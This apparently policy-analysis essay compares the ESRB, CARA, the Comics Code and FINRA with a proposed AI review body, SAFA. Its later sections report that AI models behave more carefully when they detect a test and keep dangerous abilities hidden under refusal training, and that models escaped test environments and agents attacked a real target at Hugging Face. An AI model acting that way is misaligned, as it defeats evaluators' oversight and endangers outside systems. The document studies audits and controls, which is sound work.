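The publisher of a boxed game fills in a questionnaire about violence, sex, language, gambling and other relevant content, and must explain the context, such as whether the game rewards players for violence. It also sends a video of typical play that includes the most extreme content. At least three trained raters watch the video and recommend an age category and content descriptors, such as "Blood and Gore". ESRB staff check the recommendation, sometimes against the ratings of similar games. The publisher can accept the rating or change the game and start again. After release, testers may play the game to check that the publisher disclosed everything, according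 to the ESRB's *Ratings Process*.

*Testimony of ESRB President Patricia Vance* (Vance, 2006) explains to a House subcommittee why the ESRB's raters do not play the games themselves. The rating has to appear on the box and in advertisements, so the ESRB often receives a game before anyone can play it from start to finish. Many games take 50 hours or more to finish, and the ESRB had assigned 1,133 ratings the year before. Vance also wanted raters who judged games as ordinary parents would, which expert players might not do.

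Cost alone was a weak objection to having raters play the games. If three raters each spent 50 hours on each of 1,000 games a year, they would need 150,000 hours, the work of about 75 full-time employees, which the game industry could have paid for. Vance's better argument was that players take different routes through a game, so raters could spend 50 hours on it and still miss a scene that mattered to the rating.

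Games sold only as downloads go through a faster process, which the ESRB shares with rating bodies in other countries through the International Age Rating Coalition (IARC). The developer answers a questionnaire, and software assigns a rating based on the answers. The ESRB tests some of these games after release and can quickly correct a rating on the store page, but not on a box that has already been sold.

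The automated system still depends on developers' answers and on somebody checking them. *Beneath the label*, a 2023 study, examined popular games in Google's app store that contained loot boxes, which are paid items with random contents. It found that 71 percent of them lacked the loot box warning.

### How accurate the game labels were

*Content and Ratings of Teen-Rated Video Games* (Haninger and Thompson, 2004), a Harvard School of Public Health study, compared the descriptors on game boxes with what the researchers saw when they played. They drew a random sample of 80 from the 396 Teen-rated console titles released by April 2001. One title contained two games, so they played 81 games, each for at least an hour. In 39 of them, or 48 percent, they found content that could have warranted a descriptor but did not have one.

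Games with violence were much more likely to have a matching descriptor than games with drugs. Of the 79 games with violence, 77 had one, as did 22 of the 34 with blood, but only 1 of the 12 that showed alcohol, tobacco or other drugs.

Thompson, Karen Tepichin and Haninger then studied a random quarter of the 147 Mature-rated games for current consoles, or about 36 games. The Harvard Gazette (2006) reports that 81 percent of the sample included content not mentioned on the box.

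The ESRB objected strongly. Vance (2006), in *Statement by ESRB President Patricia E. Vance*, pointed out that 97 percent of the violent games in the second study did have a violence descriptor. She said the descriptors were meant to tell parents what led to the rating or might worry them most, never to list everything in a game, so a Mature game full of shooting may not need a warning that someone smokes a cigarette. In testimony two months later, she added that the researchers had never shown an age category to be wrong, and that in an earlier study they had classed 62 percent of the play in *Pac-Man* as violent.

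Vance was right that the two sides were measuring different things. A parent who bought a Mature game and found an unlisted cigarette had probably not been badly misled. But 48 percent is high for Teen games, which parents buy for thirteen-year-olds. The researchers also played for only an hour, so a longer test could have found more.

The ESRB's own evidence was a yearly survey in which a polling firm showed parents footage from rated games. Parents called the rating "about right" in 82 percent of cases and "too strict" in another 5 percent. This is good evidence that the raters judged scenes much as parents did, but the survey could not show whether publishers had sent the raters all the scenes they needed to see.

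### The hidden scenes in *San Andreas*

In September 2004 Rockstar Games, which belonged to the publisher Take-Two, submitted *Grand Theft Auto: San Andreas* for rating. The discs contained an unfinished "sex mini-game", in which the player controlled the main character during simulated sex. The developers had cut it from the game but left it in the code. The discs also held unused images of nude female characters. Rockstar told the ESRB about neither, according to the FTC's *In the Matter of Take-Two Interactive Software, Inc., and Rockstar Games, Inc* (2006). (The FTC is the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency.)

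The ESRB's published rules did not clearly require Rockstar to mention this material. They covered content that players could unlock with cheat codes, but did not mention content they could reach only by altering the program. The ESRB rated the game Mature. Rockstar released it for the PlayStation 2 in October and for the PC and Xbox the following June.

On 9 June 2005, two days after the PC version went on sale, an outside programmer posted a program called "Hot Coffee" that made the mini-game playable. An update two days later used the hidden images to remove the women's clothes. Within weeks, console owners could reach the same scenes using codes and extra software or hardware.

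The ESRB investigated from 8 July to 20 July. It revoked the Mature rating, and Rockstar agreed not to contest a new rating of Adults Only. Under the terms announced by the ESRB (2005), Rockstar had to tell shops to stop selling the game until they had put new stickers on their copies or exchanged them for a version without the scenes. It also had to offer PC owners a patch to disable Hot Coffee.

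The IEMA, a trade group for the leading game retailers, immediately said its members would stop all sales of the game. GameSpot's *San Andreas rated AO, Take-Two suspends production* lists Wal-Mart, Best Buy and Target among the chains that pulled it. Most retailers then decided not to sell the Adults Only version, according to the FTC's *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order To Aid Public Comment* (2006). The FTC also reported that Take-Two put the cost of returned copies at $24.5 million. In September, Take-Two released a Mature-rated version without the hidden material.

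Within a week of the new rating, the House of Representatives had voted 355 to 21 in favour of an FTC inquiry, according to Jenkins (2005). The FTC accused the companies of deceptive advertising because they had advertised a Mature rating without telling buyers that the discs held unrated material that could change it. It treated the omission as deceptive because many parents would have wanted to know, even though it acknowledged that the ESRB's published rules had not required disclosure.

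The companies settled in June 2006. They paid no fine, according to GameSpot's *FTC ends 'Hot Coffee' probe*, but later violations could cost up to $11,000 each. The settlement, which could last twenty years, required them to keep a system for reviewing all the content in a game before submitting it for rating.

The ESRB also changed its rules, and since July 2005 it has required publishers to disclose or remove any relevant content locked on the disc. It introduced fines of up to $1 million for the worst failures to disclose. Take-Two lost far more than that on returns, $24.5 million, so publishers still have more to fear from shops returning a game than from a fine.

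Vance argued that no rating system could have found the scenes before release. No amount of play would have revealed them. But a programmer found them without Rockstar's help, so a specialist who searched the game's files might have found them too. The ESRB looked for content that a player would see, and had no reason under its old rules to search for anything else.

### The *Oblivion* re-rating

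Another mistake followed the next year, despite the new disclosure rule. In May 2006 the ESRB changed the rating of *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, a fantasy game by Bethesda Softworks, from Teen to Mature, mainly because the blood and gore were more detailed than in the material the raters had seen. The PC version also had a locked file that third-party software could use to show topless women. Shops got new rating stickers, and PC owners got a patch, according to the ESRB (2006).

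Bethesda accepted the new rating but said it had answered the questionnaire accurately. According to *Bethesda Issues Statement On Oblivion Re-Rating* (Carless, 2006), the company had ticked the box for "frequent" violence, the strongest choice on the form, and sent a 60-page list of explicit language, acts and scenes. Both sides could have been right, because an honest publisher can report on a form how often blood appears and still leave raters with the wrong impression of how it looks.

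In Britain, the BBFC kept its age rating of 15 for *Oblivion*. Its spokesperson told GamesIndustry.biz that a recall might be necessary if a developer had itself included content and hidden it from the board, but not in this case (*Oblivion mod prompts ESRB ratings change*).

### What an AI reviewer can see

An AI model can also have hidden dangerous abilities. Developers train models to refuse requests for help with weapons or hacking, but the training may leave the ability in place, as Amazon's researchers found with Fable 5. A reviewer who tests only how often a model refuses could miss that ability, much as the ESRB's raters missed the Hot Coffee scenes hidden in *San Andreas*.

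The ESRB's remedy was to make publishers disclose locked content. Rockstar could have complied by looking through its own files. An AI developer cannot make an equivalent list, because a model's abilities develop during training and people discover them by testing the model. A disclosure rule could still require the developer to hand over all its test results and a version of the model without the refusals. That would help a great deal, but it could not reveal an ability that nobody had thought to test for.

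The reviewer also needs enough time. The White House's June order and Hassabis's proposal both allow up to 30 days before release. Automated tests can cover many questions in that time, but a laboratory trial of whether a model helps beginners work with viruses may take longer. The ESRB needed only twelve days to investigate *San Andreas*, but anyone could already download a program that gave direct access to the hidden scenes, whereas a reviewer working before release has to find the problem first.

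Outside reviewers currently see far less than the developer does. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that most outside assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers that allow deeper access usually do so through individual contracts, and these developers can substantially influence when the work happens, what it covers and how much of it the public sees. The paper proposes giving auditors secure access to the inside of the model, its training process, company records and staff.

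It sorts audits into four levels of assurance:

- Level 1 is the best of current practice. Auditors still rely heavily on what the company tells them, and mostly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- Level 2 gives auditors more confidential information and has them look at risks across the company. Brundage and colleagues want the leading developers to reach it soon.
- Level 3 takes fewer of the company's statements on trust.
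- Level 4 would let auditors rule out serious deception by the company.

Levels 3 and 4 are not yet technically or organisationally possible, so for now even a good auditor cannot be sure that a developer has disclosed everything important. Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that evaluate or insure AI systems and could gain from a larger market for audits, but the paper's low estimate of what current audits can guarantee does not make audits easier to sell.

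Keeping test questions secret makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but it does not always make the scores more informative. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulated the market for AI models and found that switching to secret tests narrowed the gap between scores and users' satisfaction on most tests but widened it on a few. The simulation used invented companies and customers, so it can point to possible problems but is less suited to measuring them. Still, it suggests that a body like SAFA should check whether its secret tests predict how models behave after release.

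Models may also behave differently during a test. They increasingly detect when a task is artificial, and a model that is more careful when a task looks like a test will seem safer than it is. The ESRB has never had this problem, because a game disc works the same way for a rater as for a customer. AI reviewers can make their tests more realistic or study the model's internal workings, but neither method is yet reliable enough to rule this out.

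### Abilities that appear after the review

Unlike a film, which does not gain new scenes after CARA has rated it, an AI model can gain new abilities without any change to its weights. Ansari describes two ways this happens. Someone can connect the model to software that gives it tools, a memory and the ability to work through a task in steps. Users can also apply more computing power to each problem, for example by letting the model reason for longer or make many attempts.

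The effect of repeated attempts is easy to calculate. If a model succeeds at a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in k tries is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model produces a working cyberattack on 1 percent of its attempts, reviewers who let it try 20 times have an 18 percent chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An attacker who lets it try 500 times has a better than 99 percent chance of getting a working attack, if they can tell which attempt worked. Reviewers therefore need to allow for how much computing power a determined user could afford, which grows as computing becomes cheaper.

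Fine-tuning, or training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, changes the model's weights. Ansari finds that it can remove the controls built into a model. Controls outside the model, such as a cloud company's checks on its customers, can remain in place.

Developers also keep changing the models they host. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding to lapse automatically when those conditions change. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters, such as how a company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals. They would do extra reviews after a major release or serious incident, and use software to watch for smaller changes.

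CARA's rule that every copy must match the rated film would be impractical for AI models, which change so often. The ESRB's rule for additional game content is a more useful model: new content normally keeps the original game's rating, and the publisher has to submit it only if it exceeds that rating. An AI body could similarly let developers make routine changes without a new review and require one when a change might increase dangerous abilities or weaken safeguards. But a publisher can usually see whether a new scene is more violent than the old ones, while an AI developer may have to rerun the dangerous-ability tests to learn whether a change matters.

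### Released weights cannot be recalled

When Anthropic turned off Mythos and Fable in June 2026, its recall was more complete than Rockstar's recall of *San Andreas*. Shops returned unsold copies of the game, but discs already sold still contained the scenes, and the patch worked only for PC owners who chose to install it.

Even a partial recall like Rockstar's is impossible with an open-weight model. A corrected version helps users who want a safer model, but an attacker will keep the old one. A public warning still has some value because it gives possible victims time to prepare.

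Suppose reviewers discover a dangerous ability 40 days after a model's release, about as long as the ESRB took to revoke the *San Andreas* rating after Hot Coffee appeared. If the model is hosted, the developer can end the danger that day, but if anyone can download it, the danger may last until better defences make the ability useless. If that takes two years, the same mistake exposes the public for about eighteen times as long.

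This is a good reason to examine a model more strictly before its developer publishes the weights. Reviewers should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, and should fine-tune a copy to see what the model can do without them. The developer could also host the model for some months before publishing the weights, so that problems can appear while the developer can still respond to them.

Open release lets thousands of outsiders inspect a model, and some of them may find a problem that the official reviewers missed, as the programmer behind Hot Coffee did. A strict gate would delay this safety benefit. Outside inspection is very useful for faults that a later version can fix, but much less useful when the fault is an ability that helps attackers, because they get the model at the same time as the people looking for problems.

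### Harm before release

A review shortly before public release comes too late to stop models from escaping their test environments, as they did at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI. It is also too late to stop someone from stealing the weights during development, or employees from giving an unreleased model work it cannot do safely.

If SAFA refused a model, the developer could still run it internally and use it to help build the next one. A long review could also give the company more months of private use before the public or outside researchers saw the model. Brundage and colleagues therefore argue that audits should cover internal use, computer security and how a company makes safety decisions, as well as the products it sells.

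The Production Code Administration is a better precedent here than CARA, because it read scripts before the studios began filming. An AI reviewer could step in before a developer starts a very large training run, gives employees access to a new model or lets it use the internet during a test. The PCA could tell from a script roughly what the film would contain, but a reviewer could tell much less from a training plan about what the finished model will be able to do, and so would have to check again as training went on.

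No outside body could examine every intermediate version of a model. It is more practical for the developer to monitor its models continuously and for an auditor to check that the monitoring works, as in the White House accord. Unlike the accord's auditors, this auditor could also have the power to stop a test or training run when the model passes an agreed danger level.

More testing can create danger. To find out whether a model can break into computer systems, reviewers have to give it tools and let it try. If their test environment has a flaw, the model may attack a real target, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. If a second organisation repeats the developer's tests on its own computers, there is another place from which the model could escape or be stolen. If SAFA runs tests itself, the most dangerous ones would be safer inside the developer's facilities or a secure government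 laboratory, with SAFA's staff choosing the tests and watching the results.

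## Who controls the rating body, and whether its founders get easier treatment

If SAFA's staff choose the tests and judge the results, the developers should not control the staff's jobs or budget. A body is captured when it serves the firms it oversees, or the largest of them, instead of the public. A captured body may be lenient towards its members, write rules that burden their rivals, or depend on fees that members could withdraw.

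If a rating body is lenient towards its founders, their products will get better decisions than similar products from rivals. A rule can itself be unfair to rivals, even if examiners apply it evenly. A body that depends on fees has a motive to favour the firms that pay them, but this doesn't prove that it has done so.

### Ratings for studio films and independent films

The best evidence of leniency comes from Hollywood. *The Ratings Game* (Waguespack and Sorenson, 2011) examines whether CARA gave milder ratings to films distributed by members of the studios' association than to independent films with similar content.

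The researchers needed a measure of content that did not come from CARA, so they used scores from Kids-in-Mind, a website that describes the sex, violence and other material in films in detail for parents. Their sample had 2,404 films, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *PG or not PG?* They could then compare films with similar scores to see whether the rating still depended on who had made or distributed them.

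For the same level of content, association members' films got milder ratings than independent ones, and so did films by well-connected producers and directors. Directors who had made R-rated films before got stricter ratings than the content of their new films would predict.

Two university publications differ on the size of the gap. In *New Research Finds Bias in Hollywood’s Parental Guidance Ratings for Movies* (Robert H. Smith School of Business, 2010), Sorenson says that a film with a moderate Kids-in-Mind score of 12 "might be twice as likely" to get an R if an independent company distributed it. Yale Alumni Magazine reports that big-studio films on the border between PG-13 and R were 26 percent less likely to get an R, which would make independent films about 1.35 times as likely to get one.

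The two figures may cover different groups of films, or "twice as likely" may refer to odds. For example, if 65 percent of borderline independent films and 48 percent of borderline studio films got an R, the studio films would be 26 percent less likely to get one. The independents' odds of an R would be about twice as high, at 65 to 35 compared with 48 to 52.

Either gap could cost a film a lot of money. PG and PG-13 films in the sample earned 76 percent more at the box office than R films. Studios aim their most expensive films at families and teenagers, which explains part of the difference, so an R-rated drama would not necessarily earn 76 percent more with a milder rating.

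The researchers offer three explanations. Raters may feel pressure from powerful companies, think better of a film because they admire its makers, or expect a director to keep making the same kind of film. The last explanation fits the stricter treatment of directors known for R-rated films.

Studios may also be better at dealing with the raters. For instance, an experienced studio knows CARA's rule on sexual swearwords, so it can cut a second use and keep a fight scene. Two films could then have the same Kids-in-Mind score even though only one broke a specific rule. Independents may have less money for re-editing, or may not mind an R if they expect an adult audience. Some of the gap could therefore exist even if the raters treat everyone alike.

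Sorenson's example shows how hard it is to tell whether the big studios get easier ratings. He considers *Lost in Translation*, an independent film rated R, about as risqué as *Must Love Dogs*, a Warner Brothers comedy rated PG-13. But *Lost in Translation* has a strip-club scene set to a song that repeats a sexual swearword, which could earn it an R no matter who distributed it.

The right remedy depends on the cause. Hiding the distributor's name would help if raters are swayed by its prestige, but it wouldn't help an independent that doesn't know what to cut. Waguespack and Sorenson could not determine which explanation matters most.

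Leenders and Eliashberg (2011), in *The antecedents and consequences of restrictive age-based ratings*, compared film boards in nine countries and found that boards with industry representatives did not necessarily give milder ratings. An earlier version, *Antecedents and Consequences of Third-Party Products Evaluation Systems* (2006), scored industry involvement from 0 (none) to 3 (industry representatives sit on the board), with middle scores for a role in appeals or in choosing members. The United States had the strictest ratings of the eight countries in that version, with an average minimum age of about 14, compared with less than 2 in France.

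This does not contradict Waguespack and Sorenson, because a board can be strict overall and still be easier on its founders. The 2006 version used films that the major studios distributed, so it could not show how boards treated independents. Eight or nine countries are also too few to separate the industry's influence from differences in culture.

### *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* and the 2007 reforms

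Independent filmmakers had complained about CARA for years, sometimes in court, before Kirby Dick's documentary *This Film Is Not Yet Rated* opened at Sundance in January 2006. Dick hired a private investigator to identify the raters, whose names CARA kept secret. The investigator found that several no longer had young children. The film also criticised the appeals board, where studio and theatre executives decided cases while clergy sat in, and accused CARA of treating sex more harshly than violence.

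Matt Stone, one of the creators of *South Park*, gives the film's most direct evidence of favouritism. When he and Trey Parker submitted *Orgazmo* with an independent distributor, CARA gave it an NC-17 without telling them what to cut. When they made the *South Park* film for Paramount, CARA gave them detailed notes and eventually an R. Stone's account is one filmmaker's experience with two films, but if it is right, the studio got more useful guidance, whether or not the raters also applied an easier standard.

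Capital Research Center's *Organization Trends* argues more broadly that studios want mild ratings for the violent films they sell to adolescents, while their independent and foreign competitors make more films about adult sexuality, which get the NC-17s. This explains why the studios would benefit from a system that is easier on violence than on sex, but it doesn't show whether they designed it that way.

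Joan Graves, then CARA's head, replied in Adweek's *Breaking News* that CARA had rated more than 900 films the previous year. Eight of those ratings were appealed, and two appeals succeeded, one for a studio film and one for an independent film. Two successes are far too few to show that the system was fair, and filmmakers who expected to lose may not have appealed.

Adweek argues more convincingly that independents often choose subjects that studios avoid and that many American parents would not want their children to see. That could explain why independents get more R ratings overall, but it doesn't fully explain Waguespack and Sorenson's result, because they compared films with similar content scores.

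CARA's main defence is that it reflects parents' standards, which National Catholic Register's *Capture Confinement Torture Pass the Popcorn* calls reasonable. In CARA's *American Parents Views on Movie Ratings 2025* (2026), a survey of about 1,500 parents, respondents found the ratings helpful and accurate. Parents could be right about that even if CARA treated independents unfairly, since few parents compare how different distributors fare.

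In January 2007 the studios' association announced changes to the rating system. Its head, Dan Glickman, conceded that the documentary had shown the association was not explaining the system well enough (CinemaBlend, *Documentary Forces MPAA To Make Changes*), but he denied that the film had inspired the changes (ArtsJournal, *R-Rated Movies Aren’t For Little Kids After All*). Dick and his producer replied that all but one of the changes were "cosmetic" (Drees, 2007, *Director Unconvinced Of MPAA’s Proposed Ratings Revisions*).

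| Change announced in 2007 | Dick's reply | Position under the 2020 rules |
|---|---|---|
| CARA posts the senior raters' names online | Most raters stay secret and unaccountable | The public can learn the names of the chair and senior raters only |
| Raters leave once their children are grown | The chair and all three senior raters had adult children | Raters leave when all their children are 21; the chair and senior raters may have children of any age |
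| CARA formalises training | Former raters said they had no training | The chair keeps a training curriculum |
| Filmmakers may cite similar scenes in other films on appeal | Welcome, but other restrictions remain | Overturning a rating still takes two-thirds of the votes |
| Some appeals board members come from outside the studios and theatre chains | Studios and theatre chains keep most seats | They still have most seats |

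The right to cite other films was the most useful change, although officials would not promise to follow precedent, according to Benton Institute's *Hollywood Rethinks Its Ratings Process* (2007). Access Online's *MPAA to Become More Accessible to Filmmakers* (2007) reports that CARA also appointed someone to advise filmmakers on scripts and explain the process. That could help independents who had trouble finding out what to cut. None of the announced changes required CARA to check whether members and independents got the same rating for similar content.

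### The Comics Code and the end of EC's comics

The 1954 Comics Code banned the words "horror" and "terror" from titles. It allowed "crime" if the word did not appear alone on the cover and was not much larger than the rest of the title. The code also banned vampires, werewolves, ghouls and the walking dead from the stories.

William Gaines's company, EC, published *The Vault of Horror*, *Tales from the Crypt*, *The Haunt of Fear* and *Crime SuspenStories*. Gaines believed his competitors had written the rules to get rid of him. EC stayed out of the new association at first, so it had no part in adopting the code. The association's president, John Goldwater, had co-founded Archie, whose teenage comedies lost almost nothing under the rules. Also, once the code had banned horror stories, banning a word from titles added little protection for children, but it could destroy a brand that readers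 recognised.

However, the title rule would have removed only one of EC's three horror comics. The rules on stories hurt EC more, and they also hurt some of the association's members. Atlas, which later became Marvel, published more horror titles than EC, and Harvey published *Tomb of Terror*.

EC was also in serious trouble before the code existed. In April 1954, Gaines told the senators that a cover showing a woman's severed head was in good taste for a horror comic, and newspapers reported the remark widely. Wholesalers were sending his comics back. In mid-September, about six weeks before the association adopted the code, he announced that he would stop publishing horror.

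Public anger therefore explains why the industry had to act on horror. Competition helps explain why publishers agreed so easily to such broad bans, because most of them gave up little, and the code could be unfair to EC even if nobody had plotted against the company.

Gaines then tried publishing milder comics without the seal, but wholesalers would not carry them, so he joined the association. In late 1955, its administrator objected to "Judgment Day", a story against racial prejudice, because its hero was a black astronaut, although the code had no rule against that. EC's editor Al Feldstein later said the administrator gave way after Gaines threatened to make the dispute public. Gaines soon stopped publishing comic books but kept *Mad*, which he had turned into a magazine that the code did not cover.

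An AI safety rule could likewise burden some developers much more than others. Suppose SAFA required developers to be able to withdraw a dangerous model within a day. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could meet the rule for the models they host, but nobody could meet it for an open-weight model. The rule would still have a real safety purpose.

A rule that burdens rivals therefore isn't enough to prove capture. The rule is more suspicious if the founders lose nothing under it, or if a cheaper one would protect the public equally well. SAFA would be more convincing if it also adopted rules that cost its founders money, such as limits on their internal use of unreleased models.

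### Who pays, who hires and who hears appeals

CARA is a division of the Motion Picture Association (MPA). Under the MPA's rules, the MPA chairman appoints CARA's head, with the agreement of the theatre owners' president. The head chooses the raters and can decide how long they serve. According to the MPA's *Charles H. Rivkin*, the chairman is responsible both for advocating policies that help the film industry and for the rating system.

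The ESRB, a non-profit body, also pays for its work with fees from the companies whose products it rates.

| | CARA | ESRB | FINRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent or founder | Studios' association, with theatre owners | Game publishers' association | Brokers' and stock exchange regulators |
| Main income | Fees that rise with a film's cost and the distributor's income | Fees for rating boxed games | Fees from brokerage firms |
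| Examiners | Parents with no other tie to entertainment | Trained raters without ties to the game industry | Professional staff |
| Appeals | Mostly film companies and theatre chains | Publishers, retailers and other professionals | Internal panel, then the SEC and federal courts |

The examiners at CARA and the ESRB are fairly independent, but the industry has a large role in appeals. Movie Mom's *MPAA's New Check the Box Ratings* complains that filmmakers can ask CARA to reconsider a rating but parent groups can't. Appeals can therefore correct ratings that are too strict but not ones that are too mild, so they would make ratings more lenient on average even if the judges were completely honest.

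Fees alone probably put little pressure on CARA to please any one studio, because a studio that dislikes its rating has no competing body to pay instead. Credit-rating agencies faced more of this pressure before the 2008 financial crisis, because a bank could take its business to an agency that gave higher ratings. Studios have power over CARA mostly as a group, through the association that owns it and appoints its head. There seems to be no documented case of CARA or the ESRB changing a rating to protect its income.

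The clearest evidence that money may affect judgement comes from medicine. In 2005 an advisory committee to the US drug regulator voted on whether the painkiller Vioxx, which raised the risk of heart attacks, should be on the market. Leenders and Eliashberg report that the ten members who had consulted for makers of such drugs voted 9 to 1 in favour. The full committee voted 17 to 15 in favour, but without those ten it would have voted 14 to 8 against. The ten may have voted as they did because they knew more about the drug's benefits.

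An AI body would depend on each of its members more than FINRA does. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, puts FINRA's budget at $1.3 billion and its membership at more than 3,000 firms. That is an average of roughly $430,000 per firm, or 0.03 percent of the budget, although the largest brokers pay far more. If SAFA's members shared its costs equally, one departure would remove a third of the budget with three founders, or about 8 percent with twelve members. Founders could reduce this risk by paying several years in advance, and a law could make the fees compulsory.

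### Criticism of FINRA and the case for a small membership

*A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports several complaints that FINRA is too lenient, even though a government agency supervises it. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of putting the brokerage firms that fund it ahead of investors. Whistleblowers say it does little about bad brokers at large firms such as JPMorgan Chase. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are so low that some large firms would rather pay an occasional fine than pay to comply with the rules.

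FINRA also gained the power to label high-risk brokerages "restricted" as a warning to investors. It labeled no firms in the first year, according to the consultancy SLCG, which thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, so it has some stake in the subject, and other analysts might count fewer.

Thomas replies that any regulator faces capture. Technology companies already lobby governments in private, and he would rather have a formal process that lets outsiders see and comment on proposed rules. He also thinks a dozen AI developers would be easier to watch than thousands of brokers, among whom a fraudster like Bernie Madoff could hide. He doubts that compliance costs would keep new competitors out, since a frontier model already costs billions of dollars to build.

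A developer would find it harder to go unnoticed in a body with few members, but the body could still favour a developer whose conduct everyone could see. Each member would also have more power, as Thomas acknowledges, so he wants independent directors, protection for whistleblowers and a government agency willing to intervene. SAFA's published plan includes no such agency, so his reply works better for his own proposal than for SAFA.

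His argument about costs is also stronger for companies than for open development in general. A developer that can spend billions on training can afford a safety audit, but no amount of money would make an open model meet a rule that only hosted models can satisfy.

### Who would control SAFA

SAFA may eventually judge its three founders' models and their rivals'. The founders had been discussing it before Dario Amodei publicly called for companies to coordinate on testing and auditing, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*.

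李 reports that some people in the industry feared rivals would have little say in writing the standards, because Meta and many open-source developers were likely to be outside the first round.

Being left out at first isn't obviously a punishment for Meta, since it wouldn't have to go through reviews. But Meta could later have to follow rules its competitors wrote without it, as EC did when it joined the comics association.

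SAFA would also set the threshold for review, which could help the founders wherever they put it. Suppose the founders' best models score 90, 86 and 84, and a rival's open-weight model scores 70. With a threshold of 80, the rival avoids a review, but customers who insist on a reviewed model can choose only from the founders' models. With a threshold of 65, the rival must pass tests that the founders designed. Someone without a model to sell should set the threshold before seeing the scores. The founders also have an advantage in choosing benchmarks because they know how their unreleased models perform.

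The choice of leaders matters too. Besides Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, the list of possible leaders included Sriram Krishnan, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, and the investor David Friedberg, according to 李. Possible science advisers included Beth Barnes, who founded the AI evaluation group METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Some may no longer be candidates.

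Barnes and Christiano are well qualified, and both used to work at OpenAI. Few people who know enough to judge frontier models have never worked for a developer or taken money from one, so banning all such ties would exclude much of the expertise SAFA needs. Christiano's current seat on the board of a founder's parent foundation is a more serious conflict than a past job. If he became an adviser, he should give up the seat or recuse himself from decisions about OpenAI and its close competitors.

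### How the proposed safeguards have worked elsewhere

A common proposal is to give the rating body's board an independent majority. FINRA's rules already require this, and its critics still find FINRA too lenient. Every CARA rater comes from outside the entertainment industry, yet Waguespack and Sorenson found that the studios' films received milder ratings. Independent people can still admire a famous company, rely on what it tells them, or know that its association employs their boss.

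Voting rules can also weaken a majority. Suppose SAFA had eight directors, three from the founders and five independent. The five could refuse a release under a simple-majority rule, but a two-thirds rule would require six votes, so the founders' three directors could block any refusal by voting together.

Experts might also be lenient. Leenders and Eliashberg found that film boards with experts in fields such as psychology tended to give milder ratings than boards of parents or other laypeople, and that larger boards were stricter. The experts may have known that some scenes do less harm than parents fear. SAFA needs experts to understand its tests, but an independent expert may judge a risk acceptable when most of the public would not.

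The best-known case of giving the public seats on a self-regulator's board comes from finance. In 1994, two professors noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many popular shares, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide. FINRA's predecessor was responsible for policing those dealers. The SEC later required it to have more varied boards, including voting seats for the public, although outsiders had found the problem by studying published prices.

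Government appointees can also bring political pressure. Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that the next director resigned after about three months. If SAFA had public seats, fixed terms would make it harder for the industry or the White House to remove someone over an unwelcome decision.

Held-out tests work only if developers never see the questions, but Thomas suggests lending developers' research and safety staff to the committees that write audit rules. If those employees also saw the tests, the founders might learn the questions while outsiders did not. Test writers should therefore not go back to work for a developer until SAFA has retired the questions they wrote.

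Test designers can still influence the result when the tests are secret. In Dave and colleagues' simulation, whether private tests made scores more informative depended on how the designers weighted different abilities. A body that gave heavy weight to a founder's strongest area could favour that founder without leaking a question. An outside reviewer should check the weights as well as the security of the tests.

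Unlike film raters, who see the studio's name and famous actors, the people grading a model's answers for SAFA could work without knowing the model's name. Graders might still recognise some models by their style, and the people running the tests would usually know which developer they were dealing with. Even so, blind grading would take little extra work and would reduce the effect of admiration, which may have helped the studios.

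Favouritism would be easier to detect if SAFA published reasons for its decisions. CARA publishes a short descriptor with each rating but keeps the raters' ballots secret. SAFA could publish the rule it applied, the general result and an explanation of any difference from earlier cases. It would have to withhold details that could help an attacker, but could show them to a government supervisor. Competitors and independent scientists should also be able to appeal an approval, because appeals open only to the developer would repeat CARA's bias towards leniency.

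Statistics would be less useful for detecting favouritism than they were for film. At 30 models a year, SAFA would need about 80 years to match Waguespack and Sorenson's sample of 2,404 films. Outsiders would have to compare individual decisions instead, which they could do only if SAFA published its reasons.

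## How standards change over time

A rating body can treat every company alike and still become more lenient over time. Ratings drift is a gradual change in what a given rating allows, and people usually call it ratings creep when standards loosen. Parents can easily miss it, because a PG-13 film made today has the same label as one made in 1985. A body that reviews AI models would have drifted in the same way if it approved a model this year with abilities that would have led it to block the release two years earlier.

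### How researchers measure drift

To see whether standards have changed, researchers take one rating category, such as PG-13, have people outside the rating body score the violence, sex or swearing in each film, and check whether the scores rise over time.

The average violence score of PG-13 films can rise even if raters haven't become more lenient, because studios may be making more films close to the limit. Suppose PG-13 allows scores up to 6, and studios make equal numbers of films scoring 4, 5 and 6, so the average is 5. If 70 percent of the films later score 6, 20 percent 5 and 10 percent 4, the average rises to 5.6 although the limit hasn't changed.

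A better test compares films with the same content in different years. Standards have loosened if

P(PG-13 or milder | s, t)

rises with the year t while the content score s stays the same. The scores themselves also have to mean the same thing throughout, and the people who score films for parents could drift too.

### What happened to PG-13

Hollywood added PG-13 in 1984 after parents complained about *Indiana Jones and the Temple of Doom*, a PG film in which a villain pulls a beating heart out of a man's chest. According to the Motion Picture Association, the film's director, Steven Spielberg, raised the problem with the association's head. The new category sat between PG and R. It could give a stricter rating to films that would have been PG, but it could also be applied to films that would have been R, which children of any age could then see without a parent.

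*Violence, Sex, and Profanity in Films* (Thompson and Yokota, 2004) compared the ratings of films released from 1992 to 2003 with content scores from two websites for parents. The sample had 1,906 films, according to The Harvard Crimson's *HSPH Finds Movies More Violent*. The Harvard Gazette's *Study finds 'ratings creep'* (2004) reports that violence increased in PG and PG-13 films, sex in PG, PG-13 and R films, and profanity in PG-13 and R films.

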